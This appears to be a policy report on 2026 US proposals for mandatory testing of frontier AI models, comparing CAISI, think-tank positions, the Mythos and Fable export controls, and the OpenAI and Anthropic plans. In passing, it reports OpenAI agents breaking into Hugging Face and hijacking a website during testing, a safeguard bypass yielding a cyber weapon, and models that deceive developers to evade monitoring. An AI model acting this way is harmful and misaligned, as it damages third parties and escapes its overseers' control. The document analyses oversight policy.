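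Business users care a great deal about who gets a powerful model first. Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, praised the order for giving trusted defenders a path to early access. But the government gets access before they do, so a bank might wait up to 30 days for a model that could find security flaws in its software. Companies not selected for early access would wait longer. By the day of the signing, Anthropic had added another 150 organisations to the small group with access to Mythos, which helped them but also showed how much depends on who is selected. BSA's demand for early access by defenders therefore applies to both developers and the government. A compulsory test could meet that demand if Congress let vetted defenders work with the model during the review.

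The frontier developers themselves no longer agreed. OpenAI called the order an important step but published a plan for mandatory CAISI testing the same day, The Decoder reported in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. That week, OpenAI also said it would comply with the voluntary order, according to Dent (2026), *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*. Anthropic also called the order an important step, and proposed a mandate of its own later in June.

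OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the October 2024 letter, alongside Google, Meta and TechNet. An association whose members disagree about mandatory testing can safely ask for a better-funded institute, but it would have to side with some members against others if it supported or opposed a legal requirement. That may be why TechNet's 2026 statement is so general. For the same reason, an association's letter is weak evidence of what any one member wants.

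### Whether voluntary testing is enough

OpenAI and Anthropic signed federal testing agreements in 2024, when no law required them to, and renegotiated them under Trump. By May 2026, five developers had agreements with CAISI. Companies can cooperate without a mandate, and a developer that wants help may give testers more useful access than one doing the minimum the law requires.

Meta was not among the five, although no one can withdraw a model after Meta publishes its weights. The Congressional Research Service found in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency. It also warned that the new programme could leave gaps if developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly or the review was too short.

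Under the order, Heron's developer can decline the review without penalty and release the model on 1 May. Officials may then learn what Heron can do at the same time as its customers. Companies that already value federal expertise or government contracts are the most likely to accept a review. A developer with weak security, little money or an alarming test result has more reason to decline, although its model may be the one that most needs testing. This is the main weakness of the associations' position, and a larger budget for CAISI would not fix it.

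The government has other ways to put pressure on a company. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute, and Anthropic sued to overturn the designation. The export-control order followed in June. Anthropic had taken part in federal testing for almost two years, but this did not protect it from either measure. NetChoice had worried about how a future president might treat AI companies, but heavy pressure came under the present one. A developer cannot tell from the text of the order what consequences it would face for declining. A narrow legal duty, with stated grounds for action and a right to go to court, could be more predictable for companies than an invitation from officials who hold unrelated powers over them.

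Funding is a problem under both voluntary and mandatory testing. CAISI's budget is already small, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the June order relies on existing funds. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. A mandate would worsen both problems by bringing in more models, unless Congress paid for more testers and better security. The associations were right to ask for funding in 2024, whether or not they are right to oppose mandates.

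The Federation of American Scientists, which helped organise the April 2024 letter, has since become impatient with voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, it warned in a post of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". In an October policy memo, it called for independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners under the June order. These changes would make the voluntary programme fairer, but published criteria would not make an unwilling developer join it.

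The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and the fourth hacking incident that Anthropic disclosed in September both involved companies with federal testing agreements, which is hard to reconcile with the view that expertise and goodwill are enough. But a mandatory test shortly before release could have come too late to prevent the July break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

Preventing that kind of accident would require rules for the test itself, such as isolating the network, limiting what agents can reach and having someone ready to stop the run. CAISI could write these rules now as a voluntary standard, and most developers would have good reason to follow them because they do not want their agents attacking third parties. A law could go further by requiring every frontier developer, including those that have never signed an agreement with CAISI, to take these precautions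 and report failures promptly.

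## National-security think tanks after Claude Mythos

Before April 2026, think tanks that wanted the government to test AI models for security reasons had to argue mostly from forecasts. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

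Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic was making claims about its own product, but outsiders could check the three flaws above because software maintainers had patched them.

The announcement led an administration that had spent a year opposing AI rules to consider them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked of an order under which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe". An essay in Lawfare adds that other officials floated strict licensing, which it describes as an overreaction. Trump settled for the voluntary order in June. Officials could understand Mythos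 as a security problem without accepting any theory about superintelligence, and they could see that one company alone had decided who would get the model.

A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argued that officials had overstated the added danger, because much commercial software already had flaws that attackers could exploit. But an easy way to find flaws is more dangerous when many of them are unpatched.

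### The security case for government testing

The security case begins with the limits of what developers can know. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) argued that developers lack both the expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to national security. A developer can measure how often its model breaks into a test network, but it probably does not know which power-station controllers a foreign intelligence service is already trying to break into. The officials who do know may not be free to tell it.

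This advantage is useful only if the testers can see the classified intelligence. Khan notes that CAISI's staff would need security clearances, and that other agencies have no workable way to supply classified data for tests at the Commerce Department. She warns that arranging this may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

Some tests are also too dangerous to publish. A thorough test on weaponising a pathogen would help readers learn how to do it, and a developer that knew the tasks in a hacking test could train its model to score well or badly on them. Classifying the benchmark under Trump's June order is therefore easier to defend than withholding the rules around it. However, outside researchers cannot check a classified test for mistakes.

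Officials also want warning before a release. Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The federal cybersecurity agency responded to the faster pace of attacks by giving civilian agencies 72 hours to patch the most dangerous flaws. Few hospitals or water companies could work that fast, so a month's notice of what a new model can do would help them. To give that notice, the government needs early access to the model but not the power to stop its release.

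Notice given shortly before a release may still come late, because developers usually use their best models internally first. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the testing of these internal models voluntary and uneven. It recommends that CAISI negotiate agreements to evaluate them, since existing agreements seem to cover only models that companies plan to release.

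Finally, foreign governments may steal a model or copy its abilities. In a 2024 study on securing model weights, RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, identified 38 ways to attack them. An adversary can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Testing doesn't prevent theft or copying, but officials can use the results to judge how much damage a theft would do, and so which models need the most expensive protection.

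### What the think tanks recommend

Egan and her co-authors wanted CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks, with enough money to do it. They proposed that the White House science office work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory testing, to be used only if voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. They reasoned that early rules would rest on projections, but that a government that waited for proof might face a disaster first, and that the public reaction could set back American AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. A reserve plan is a sensible answer if someone decides beforehand what would count as inadequate.

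CSIS looked instead for measures on which legislatures already agree. Its comparison covers six state bills, the European Union's code of practice, an international set of company commitments and Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal. Almost all would have developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. CSIS suggests that Congress build on this agreement. Compulsory outside evaluation is not part of it:

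- New York's legislators dropped it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.
- California's added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and then took it out.
- Illinois's kept it.

A federal testing mandate would thus go further than most states have. But the comparison is evidence of what legislatures will pass, and a measure can be easy to pass because it requires little of anyone.

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to prepare ways of "pacing" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, responded by asking Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, several times its present budget, and let it advise senior officials and companies directly. The institute would also require developers to disclose how they manage the risks of automating their research. It wants federal guidelines for protecting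 model weights, tested in a government facility. It rules out any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

| Work | Main recommendation | Compulsory testing | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues, for CNAS | CAISI as lead agency on AI risks | A plan held in reserve | No veto proposed |
| CSIS | A federal law built on what states share | Developers' own risk assessments | The developer decides, as in the state laws |
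| Khan, for the Institute for Security and Technology | Build the means of testing before preempting states | Examines how a mandate could work | Sees a safety cost in having no power to stop a release |
| Institute for Progress | A much larger CAISI | Disclosure only | CAISI advises |

Other proposals centre on CAISI too. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" that would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate the response to a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should pass a law making CAISI the lead evaluator, instead of relying on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies as the June order does.

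These security specialists would require less of AI developers than the Future of Life Institute or Anthropic would. Most of them regard the American lead over China as a security interest in itself, so they think a rule that slows developers harms national security as well as business. They also want the government to learn more before it decides anything.

The think tanks and safety advocates share some funders, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, paid for the CNAS study, although CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI-safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported the Institute for Progress. CSIS takes money from governments, companies and foundations.

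### What an evaluator without a veto can achieve

OpenAI's June plan gives CAISI no veto. Khan describes CAISI's role under the plan as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). In her reading, "mandatory" then means something closer to "advisory".

Such an evaluator could still be useful. Officials would have their own findings instead of the developer's summary. Warnings would be public, so customers and insurers could see if a company ignored one, and the warning might be used as evidence in court after a disaster. Khan thinks publicity and later liability would work for most risks, but not for catastrophes.

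OpenAI proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised evaluation. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable ideas in the plan because the government controls its own purchases. As written, though, the rule requires only that a model be evaluated, whatever the result, so Heron could still qualify after its six successful break-ins.

Khan worries more about who writes the tests. CAISI would develop its methods with the developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. Whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so companies could weaken the rules without any change to the statute. A veto would not fix this, because an agency using a poor test would approve dangerous models with more authority. Khan wants the methods published and independently validated, with the public body writing the final version. Publishing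 the methods is hard to reconcile with classified tests, so those tests would depend more on the independent validators, who would need security clearances.

Khan reads the House's draft Great American AI Act as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects specialists' pay and classified computing to strain that budget more than the cost of running the models. Most of the specialists would come from the companies whose models they would examine, so even with enough money, CAISI would need rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon its staff could return to those companies.

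### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the government stopped a release without a testing statute. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to have an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the requirement as covering access to the Mythos and Fable models by any foreign person, including foreign employees of Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off Mythos 5 and its new consumer model, Fable 5, for everyone.

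The legal basis was plausible but untested. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That rule fits model weights best, but people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so it was doubtful that remote use counted as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests the law did not already cover it. A control on the weights alone would mainly have denied access to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

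The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. According to the statement, this turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

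Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models. Tech Policy Press mentions a later single-source report that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody in government had raised this with it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

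Officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. As Lau and colleagues recount, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had blocked the technique in question and, according to DW, had promised to look for security risks and address them. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls the arrangement an "ad hoc regulatory regime".

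OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations at the White House's request. It had not planned to do so and had received no formal order.

### Whether the episode supports a mandate

A law that only required testing before release would probably have changed little. Anthropic says that it, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. The dispute was about how to respond to a bypass found after the launch, and no rule specified how serious a bypass had to be before a model was withdrawn. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough, no developer could release a new model.

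The episode is a better argument for a statute that sets standards and a procedure, and Rozenshtein asked Congress for both. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wanted a statutory framework for testing and approving frontier models, according to CyberScoop. House members questioned the new use of export law in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models, but only under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

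The case against official discretion is just as strong. In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to make vetting compulsory but could build a voluntary system with existing agencies. After the June orders, Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the administration's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control the government's fastest and least accountable tool.

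If Sacks described the danger correctly, however, officials would have been reckless to wait weeks for a court ruling. Congress could let the government suspend a model for a few days while a judge with a security clearance examined the evidence, including whether rival models could do the same thing. Under such a law, Anthropic could have shown the judge what GPT-5.5 could do.

A testing statute alone would not remove the power Lutnick used. A commerce secretary who disliked a test result could send another letter unless Congress also made the new procedure the only way to withdraw a model from sale. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading and would prefer better domestic regulation.

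Anthropic's refusal in June of a request to withdraw a model also bears on the CNAS paper's condition for compulsory testing. In April, the company had held back Mythos Preview and briefed officials without any legal duty to do so. Voluntary cooperation worked only while the company and the government agreed, and a law would matter when they disagree.

### Objections to testing by security agencies

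The most practical objection is secrecy. Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. A company cannot fix a fault or contest a finding without seeing the evidence. Congress could require the government to show its evidence to the developer's employees who hold security clearances and to publish a summary, which would protect most secrets.

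Government review can also delay access for the people who defend computer systems. CEPA argued in another article that the June shutdown hurt those defenders and angered Europeans. When Mythos 5 came back, American organisations on the government's list got it first, and a European hospital trying to patch its systems had to wait. Any testing law should therefore let vetted defenders, including some in allied countries, use a model during the review.

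Security agencies also have their own interests. The NSA, which picks the models covered by the June order, breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. It may sometimes prefer that a software flaw go unfixed, or want a model for its own use. It reportedly kept its access to Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, which made it harder to believe that officials had judged the model on technical grounds alone. Giving CAISI the lead would help, but it would still depend on the NSA for much of the secret information that justifies government testing.

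Testers chosen for their knowledge of weapons and hacking will overlook other harms. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the subjects of most AI regulation. CSIS found that American state bills on frontier models set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the European rules also cover violations of rights and large-scale manipulation. A narrow test is easier to run, and Congress can deal with the other harms in other laws. But in June 2026 Trump replaced a Biden-era directive on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, which centred on civil rights and privacy, with one that directs the agencies to adopt AI faster. Civil-rights groups therefore have little reason to expect those agencies to look for discrimination when they test a model.

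## OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 proposals for mandatory testing

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for stricter rules than most of the national-security think tanks had recommended. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, the day Trump signed the voluntary testing order, and Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. Both wanted federal law to require testing of frontier models for catastrophic risks. They disagreed openly about what the government should be allowed to do after a bad result and, less obviously, about whether anyone outside the company must examine a model before its public release.

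### The two plans, provision by provision

The table sets OpenAI's blueprint beside the framework from Anthropic.

| Provision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no figure given | Developers above 10^25 training operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research |
| Which risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; recursive self-improvement | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; loss of control; automated research that could worsen the other three |
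| Who tests | The developer and CAISI, with periodic checks by assessors that CAISI certifies | The developer and an independent evaluator, with a government evaluator possible later |
| When | CAISI before public release, once it has the capacity | The developer at release; the evaluator "regularly", starting within six months of enactment |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Safety framework, a report on each major model, a risk report every six months and the evaluator's review |
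| After a bad result | CAISI recommends changes and the developer decides | Options include fines, a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on a model in use |
| State law | Preempted on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists | Preempted only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and only for functions Congress takes over |

OpenAI promised that its rules would not burden startups, but Khan called this protection "asserted rather than engineered". A startup would face the audit and the evaluation when it reached the frontier, and OpenAI did not specify where the frontier begins or who pays. Anthropic's figures are open to dispute, but a company can check whether they apply to it.

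OpenAI also left the starting date open. CAISI would begin compulsory evaluations when it had enough expertise and staff, but the blueprint does not specify who would decide when that is. If Congress kept CAISI's budget at its present level, the mandate might never begin. By contrast, Anthropic's six-month timeline could force developers to hire evaluators before many good ones exist.

Anthropic's 2026 framework covers fewer types of weapons than OpenAI's proposal or Anthropic's own 2025 transparency proposal. The 2025 proposal would have had developers describe how they handle chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Of these, the 2026 framework requires tests only for biological weapons. Anthropic explained that it chose risks whose harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The choice is defensible because a released pathogen, unlike a chemical agent,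 can spread by itself. However, developers could still skip tests that OpenAI's proposal would require.

Neither plan would clearly have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. OpenAI's reporting rule covers incidents with deployed models, but the break-in happened during a test. Anthropic's rule, which has a 15-day deadline, covers stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in at another company would probably fall outside all four categories if it hurt nobody.

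OpenAI's blueprint drops the company's March 2025 request for liability protection and rejects "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms. Anthropic's framework likewise gives compliant developers no immunity under state law. Khan pointed out that OpenAI did not specify a standard of care, so courts would not know whether liability requires negligence or only severe damage. The cost to OpenAI of dropping its request can't be estimated until Congress settles that question.

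### A model that fails a biological-weapons test

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model due for release on 1 May, does badly on a test of whether it can help people develop biological weapons. With its help, people with basic laboratory training get past an obstacle that stops a similar group using only the internet. Heron's safeguards block most dangerous requests, but testers find a way around them within a day. The developer believes an extra filter will solve the problem.

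Under OpenAI's plan, the developer gives Heron to CAISI on 1 April. OpenAI left the length of the review to Congress, so this example assumes 30 days. CAISI confirms the problem on 20 April and recommends holding Heron back until the bypass no longer works. The developer adds its filter and rejects the rest of the advice. On 1 May it publishes CAISI's findings with its own reply and releases Heron, after which CAISI can take no further action.

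Under Anthropic's framework, the developer reports its test results when it releases Heron. An independent evaluator also reviews the danger, but does so as part of the six-monthly risk report and need not finish before a release. If the developer's last report came out in February, the evaluator might not review Heron until August.

If the evaluator then finds a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on, the agency could seek any of the remedies in the table, including limits on Heron itself in an extreme case. If Congress required the agency to sue and the danger were imminent, a temporary order could take effect before a judge reviewed it, but would lapse unless the judge upheld it.

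The framework is less clear about whether the agency could stop Heron in April. The agency may act when an assessment finds a developer's models "as deployed" too dangerous, but Heron is not yet on sale. The agency could argue that Heron is already deployed because the developer's staff use it, or it could act on the grounds that a report is missing. It could also act on the developer's own assessment, but this gives the developer a reason to understate the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote more plainly in the essay he published with the framework that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards.

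OpenAI's plan therefore has the better-timed test, and Anthropic's has the stronger remedy. Congress could combine them by requiring CAISI's evaluation before release and letting a court act on the result. That would remove the worst fault of each plan, but only if CAISI had enough staff to finish the evaluations on time.

### Amodei's case for moving beyond transparency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had spent 2025 asking mainly for disclosure. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might help to kill millions of people, but it was unclear what form the danger would take or how to test for it. In his view, a law written then might have produced paperwork while missing the real risks, and disclosure would supply evidence for a better law later.

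He drew partly on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. When Anthropic set requirements for future models in advance, it found that unimportant ones could take up 95 percent of its compliance effort, while some of the largest risks were missing from the list. Such a list would be harder to correct in a statute, because Congress seldom revises statutes, while a company can quickly rewrite its own policy.

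Amodei does not mention that he called for mandatory testing in July 2023. The uncertainty he describes was at least as great then, so it does not fully explain why Anthropic later settled for transparency. Another reason he gave in the essay was that transparency seemed to be all that was politically possible.

He cited Claude Mythos Preview as his main evidence that stronger rules were now needed. He compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and used the Federal Aviation Administration as his example of a regulator. The examiner could be a government agency or one of several private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. He also wrote that the most powerful systems might later resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter controls, but he did not want Congress to legislate for those controls yet.

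Mythos supports the argument for mandatory testing most strongly on hacking. Amodei himself wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. Anthropic had reported worrying results on biological weapons since early 2025, so there is some basis for requiring tests there too. His old objection to premature rules still holds for loss of control, because no accepted test for it exists. A statute could require tests for hacking and biology now, and for loss of control only when CAISI has a method that outsiders have checked.

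### Anthropic's draft bill

In the autumn Anthropic turned the framework into legislative text and showed it privately to members of Congress. Politico obtained the draft, and CNA relayed its 16 October report in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department.

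To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC. The judge could suspend release or use of the model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

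An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals, and much of it does. It keeps the proposals for safety frameworks, reports on new models, whistleblower protection and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Its harm figures match those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which the framework had recommended. Anthropic had also listed court enforcement among its June options and suggested that Congress could start with a lighter approach.

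But the draft is narrower than the framework in several ways:

- The risk must be imminent, whereas in June a "significant" risk was enough.
- Automated AI research has gone from the list of dangers that can justify a block.
- A developer's failure to publish its reports or hire a qualified evaluator no longer appears to be a ground for stopping releases.
- A court must order any suspension, whereas one June option let the agency act directly.

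The word "imminent" could matter most. Heron's evaluator might finish on 20 April and report to Commerce by 23 April that the model gives novices real help with a biological weapon. The developer's lawyers could reply that nobody has been caught planning an attack, and that an attacker would still need months of laboratory work. If the judge agreed, the court could not act until somebody was close to using the weapon, and by then suspending Heron would do little good. Congress could avoid this by defining an imminent risk as one that would arise soon after release if anyone tried to exploit the model.

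Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no disclosed incident at a leading developer has caused damage or deaths on the scale of the draft's thresholds. This suggests that the government would rarely use its preventive power under the draft, and that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in would fall well below the thresholds. It doesn't show that the thresholds are too high, because a preventive power is useful only before the harm occurs.

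The draft would also bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This would rule out a repeat of Lutnick's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two days before that order, Anthropic had published a framework that did not propose making one procedure exclusive. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic has an interest in preventing another such order, but so do its competitors and their customers. An exclusive procedure would be dangerous only if the court were slow, and the framework's temporary orders would be a sensible remedy for that.

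The draft's treatment of state law is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said in June. The draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reporting, which are roughly the functions the framework would have let Congress take over. But the framework allowed preemption only if the federal law met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures, and the draft, with its weaker power to block, does not obviously do so. A state such as Illinois, whose legislature had just passed an audit requirement, would lose it in exchange for the draft's federal system.

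Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable." He said it went further than other frontier developers had gone but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic may also have been following Congress on the role of federal courts, which Senate negotiators were already discussing in September, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

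### OpenAI's change between July and September

OpenAI set out its position on state laws on 15 July 2026 in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws that Congress could adopt nationally, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". He warned other states against "policy creep", meaning requirements beyond published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. He argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have classified information and more resources.

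Eight weeks later, the company endorsed four more California bills. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, listed them on 9 September:

- SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 sets registration and independence rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 makes companies that sell or print synthetic genes follow federal screening standards.

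He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these before and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". OpenAI still preferred that Congress set the rules for assessors, but wanted states to act in the meantime. It had also supported independent audits in frontier-safety legislation that Massachusetts was considering.

OpenAI endorsed the four bills after they had all passed the legislature, and Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The endorsements indicate what OpenAI will tolerate, but they cannot have done much to help the bills pass.

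The same post called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. Lehane cited the abilities of OpenAI's new model, Astra, and research showing that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. He also cited an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for "extreme caution" as AI begins to speed up its own development. OpenAI offered to support bills that differed from its own design if they materially raised safety standards.

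To fill a gap in the June plan, OpenAI wanted developers to notify an organisation promptly if a model broke through the organisation's security during development or testing and accessed protected systems or confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's own agents had hijacked a German website in the spring, and company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

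Lehane also wrote that shared standards should determine when development slows or stops, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". He did not propose giving the government the power to order a stop. He referred Congress back to the June blueprint, under which CAISI cannot block a release, so OpenAI's position on its central difference with Anthropic had not changed.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI in 2026

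The other large developers showed their positions mainly by whether they signed agreements with CAISI. Google, Microsoft and xAI did, which shows that they accept voluntary federal testing. A mandate would change less for them than for Meta, which had no such agreement in May.

Microsoft, Google, Meta and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, also signed the open-weights letter. The letter opposes premature restrictions on open models, which is compatible with OpenAI's plan but hard to reconcile with the power to block in Anthropic's.

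Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published his own proposals in July, and Lehane praised them while discussing an international framework led by the United States. But support for international standards does not commit Google to a domestic testing law. Microsoft's position is hard to predict from its record, since it asked for licences in 2023 and warned against pre-approval in 2025. None of these signatures is an endorsement of compulsory testing, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's June requests did not represent an industry position.

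### Why the two companies asked for rules

A sceptic could say that both companies asked for rules they already follow. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that California's SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors had already adopted, and it voluntarily submits its models to CAISI and the British institute before release. OpenAI has had a federal testing agreement since 2024. A compulsory evaluation by CAISI, with no power to veto a release, would require little extra work from OpenAI, while a rival that had never dealt with CAISI would have to hire staff and develop procedures from scratch.

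This reading explains OpenAI's plan better than Anthropic's, but it overlooks burdens that both plans would place on the companies. OpenAI's plan would require it to publish test findings with an explanation of why it released the model anyway. Those findings might now stay private, because CAISI's current agreements do not provide for publication. Anthropic's plan would let an evaluator publicly contradict the company's account of the danger. Anthropic also proposed fines that rise with worldwide revenue. The framework gives no rate, but a 1 percent fine on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $200 million, far more than the developer would spend on testing.

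Both companies were also preparing to go public. Anthropic had already filed for its listing when it published the framework, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Investors like predictable rules, and a reputation for safety may attract customers. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of locking in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

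A stock-market listing is a weak explanation for the power to block, though, because a company that proposes letting the government take its main product off the market adds a risk for investors. The listing fits the October draft better, since that draft would make shutdowns rarer and leave them to a judge. The draft also came after the June export controls, which had shown investors how suddenly a shutdown could happen.

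Preemption of state law is a stronger reason for suspicion, especially of OpenAI. In 2025 the company wanted preemption in return for voluntary testing, and in 2026 it offered mandatory testing as well. Congress could pass preemption quickly and leave CAISI without the money to test anything, as Khan warned. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that a comprehensive federal framework should come before preemption, and its policy agenda of 3 June repeats the condition. But Congress could enact such a framework before CAISI has the staff to carry out the tests. Congress could test the company's sincerity by delaying preemption until CAISI has evaluated a set number of frontier models.

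The companies' explanation, that the models had become more dangerous, fits the dates reasonably well, since both plans appeared within about two months of Mythos. The Hugging Face break-in came too late to explain the plans, though it probably helps explain why OpenAI went further in September. A common rule would also solve a competitive problem, because a company that delays a dangerous model on its own may lose customers to one that does not.

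Politics probably mattered too. In 2025, a company that asked for binding rules would have been opposing a new administration. By June 2026, officials had discussed compulsory vetting themselves, which made the request less risky. Politics does not explain everything, because Trump still did not want a new law. On 14 September, five days after OpenAI asked for mandatory rules, he said existing powers were adequate. The best explanation seems to be that Mythos changed what the companies expected the government to do, and each then proposed the rules it could most easily accept.

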